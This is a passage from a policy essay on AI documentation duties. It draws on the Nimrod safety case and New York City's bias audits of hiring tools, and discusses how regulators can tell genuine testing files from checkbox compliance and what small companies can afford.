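One crash can't show how often safety cases fail, since governments don't hold inquiries into planes that land safely. But it disproves the simplest defence of documentation duties, that people who have to write about hazards will look for them. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and still didn't examine the hazards carefully enough. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. A chatbot that has served millions of people for two years without a known disaster will also seem "safe anyway" to the staff who write its file, and they may treat the testing as a formality.

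Britain kept using safety cases after the inquiry. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. Many aimed to clarify who was responsible and simplify the process, according to *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the best-studied documentation duty for AI. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (Mayuga, 2025, *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*). Mayuga described the law to the city council while head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

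The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't cover age, so if the CV company sold its tool in New York, the audit wouldn't have to include its thin evidence on applicants over 55.

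For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets that definition, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning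 that when an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has a tool the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The clients' lawyers may well have advised this, because the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

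Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the results from the earlier collection less than it seems to, because a report can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The later collection was also much larger.

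Some of the audits could not have detected bias. In at least one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Those scores didn't depend on an applicant's group, so the audit was bound to produce a good result however the tool treated real applicants. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. One audit that relied entirely on test data displayed its results on a dashboard where every light was green.

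Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

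Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, which is comfortably above 0.8, but 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27. Under worst-case assumptions like the first, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for documents that employers and vendors presented as proof of fairness.

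The law leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the auditor or a standards body must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may also leave out data from particular periods if the report discloses this.

Officials could have caught some of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology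 office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

The evidence from New York therefore strongly supports most of the charge. Companies produced documents, and officials reviewed them superficially. It is harder to say whether the tools changed. Wright and colleagues write that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination, because they can't see which employers use which tools. They did find one employer that had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, which may have helped applicants there but didn't improve the tools.

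Defenders of documentation can fairly object that this was a weak law. It did not require anyone to fix a biased tool, and it relied on complaints from applicants who usually did not know that a tool had rejected them. Enforcement may now improve. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. If the audits improve over the next two years while the law's text stays the same, that would be good evidence that enforcement was the main problem.

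### How little is known about AI

Apart from New York's law, there seems to be very little direct evidence on whether documentation duties change what AI developers test, fix or withhold. The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and California's SB 53 is less than a year old. The study of recalled medical devices couldn't show whether missing validation had caused any of the recalls. Studies of published AI reports mostly count what the reports contain, and a developer could fill in every field without making its models any safer.

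New York's auditors have made it fairly clear that some companies hide a bad result if publishing it could cost them more than the fine. This is a reason to have companies send full results to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's Code of Practice does, though the public then gets less information.

The EU's deadline will give researchers a chance to compare CV tools launched just before it, which don't need a technical file, with tools launched just after it, which do. They could run all the tools on the same 5,000 applications and compare how they treat women, older people and people with career gaps. They would also need results from before the deadline, because companies that hurry to avoid the rules may have had worse tools to begin with. Somebody would have to start collecting those results soon. Researchers could also ask each company which faults it found while preparing its file,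 and check whether those faults are still in the product.

### Telling a working file from a checkbox file

Officials have to judge companies' files before that study is done, and the failures in London, New York and California suggest which signs to look for. A dishonest company can fake all of them, but some are harder to fake than others.

As with a bank's validators, the most convincing evidence is a test that delayed a release or changed the product, because a delay costs the company money. A file might record that the CV tool's launch moved from April to June after a test showed that the tool marked down applicants with career breaks. The company could fake this delay by setting an April date it never meant to keep. The official can ask whether customers had heard about the April date, and can rerun the failed test on the old and new versions. If both get the same result, the company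 didn't fix the problem.

A file from real testing also contains failures. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. Perhaps all the tools were good, but a pass means little if the auditor never fails anything. Companies that know failures make a file more credible may include a few harmless ones, such as slow replies or a misspelt button. It helps to check whether any of the failures would embarrass the company, and whether customers have complained about things that the file doesn't mention.

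A company can easily fake a threshold dated before the results by backdating the document. It can avoid suspicion by sending the threshold to the regulator or a notary before the test. To keep the threshold secret, it can send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The company could still run the test privately, score 91% and then register a threshold of 90%, though bills for computing time might reveal the earlier run.

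An official can check whether the text is about this particular system by replacing the product's name with a competitor's. If a paragraph still makes sense, it probably came from a template. In New York, several employers posted audits of the same vendor's tools with many identical figures. This may have been legitimate, because the law lets employers pool their data, but a reader couldn't tell how the tools treated applicants at any one company. Specific text used to be some evidence of effort, but a language model can now write 40 pages about a product from its manual in a few minutes. The official should therefore pick a detail, such as the two-column CVs that the tool misread, and ask for the log entry behind it.

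Finally, a named person should be able to explain the file. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case, and each could assume that another had checked the hard parts. A company can coach a spokesperson, but coaching helps less if the official picks a failure at random from the logs and asks what happened next, or asks to see the test run again. New York City has told the Comptroller that it will use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which should reveal more than rereading the published summaries. Officials should allow for good engineers who explain things badly, and for people who have changed jobs since the test.

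None of these signs is conclusive, and neither is the absence of one. A careful company, for example, may never have had to delay anything. If regulators publish a list of signs and score files against it, companies will write files that score well. Companies will find it harder to prepare for an official who picks a claim at random and traces it back to the raw outputs. This takes longer per claim than reading the summary, but an official with a day for each file will probably learn more from tracing three claims than from reading 300 pages of policies.

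### What small companies can afford

Critics also object to the cost, and small companies have a real complaint. Much of the work on a technical file is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten million. Suppose a file costs €100,000 to prepare. That's 2% of a year's sales for a CV company with a turnover of €5 million, but 0.001% for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The large company may even welcome the rule if it drives smaller competitors out of the market. The small one may buy a template and fill in the blanks, so a duty that is too heavy can produce the checkbox file that critics expect.

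But the number of employees is a poor guide to the harm a product can do. The CV company has 40 people, and its tool can still reject many thousands of applicants. The usual answer is to make duties proportionate, which requires deciding what to cut.

In the California study, citing employers for lacking a written programme had no detectable benefit, whereas citing them for not finding hazards, investigating injuries or training staff did. This suggests cutting general descriptions of policy first. For the CV company, the equivalent of fixing hazards would be to test more than 60 applicants over 55. Collecting another 540 applications and having three recruiters spend five minutes each on every one would take 135 hours of recruiters' time. At €40 an hour, that is €5,400, a small part of the €100,000, and an inspector would learn more about the tool from the results than from a longer chapter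 on the company's quality policy. A simplified form for small companies is a good idea if it shortens that chapter but still requires the sample size.

Companies can also share the work of testing. A New York employer with 30 applicants a year has too few for a meaningful audit of its own, so the law sensibly lets it pool its data with other users of the same tool. But employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that looks fair with one cut-off may look unfair with another. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's posted audit came from that employer. The audit report could state each employer's share of the data and its cut-off score in a line or two.

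Unclear rules are also expensive. Wright and colleagues expect some cautious firms to pay for audits they don't need, partly because auditors have a service to sell, while others declare themselves exempt. If New York had followed the EU in making companies explain their exemptions, even in one sentence on a website, it would have taken each employer perhaps an hour. The students would then have found an explanation on far more of those websites, and the city would have had a list of claims to check.
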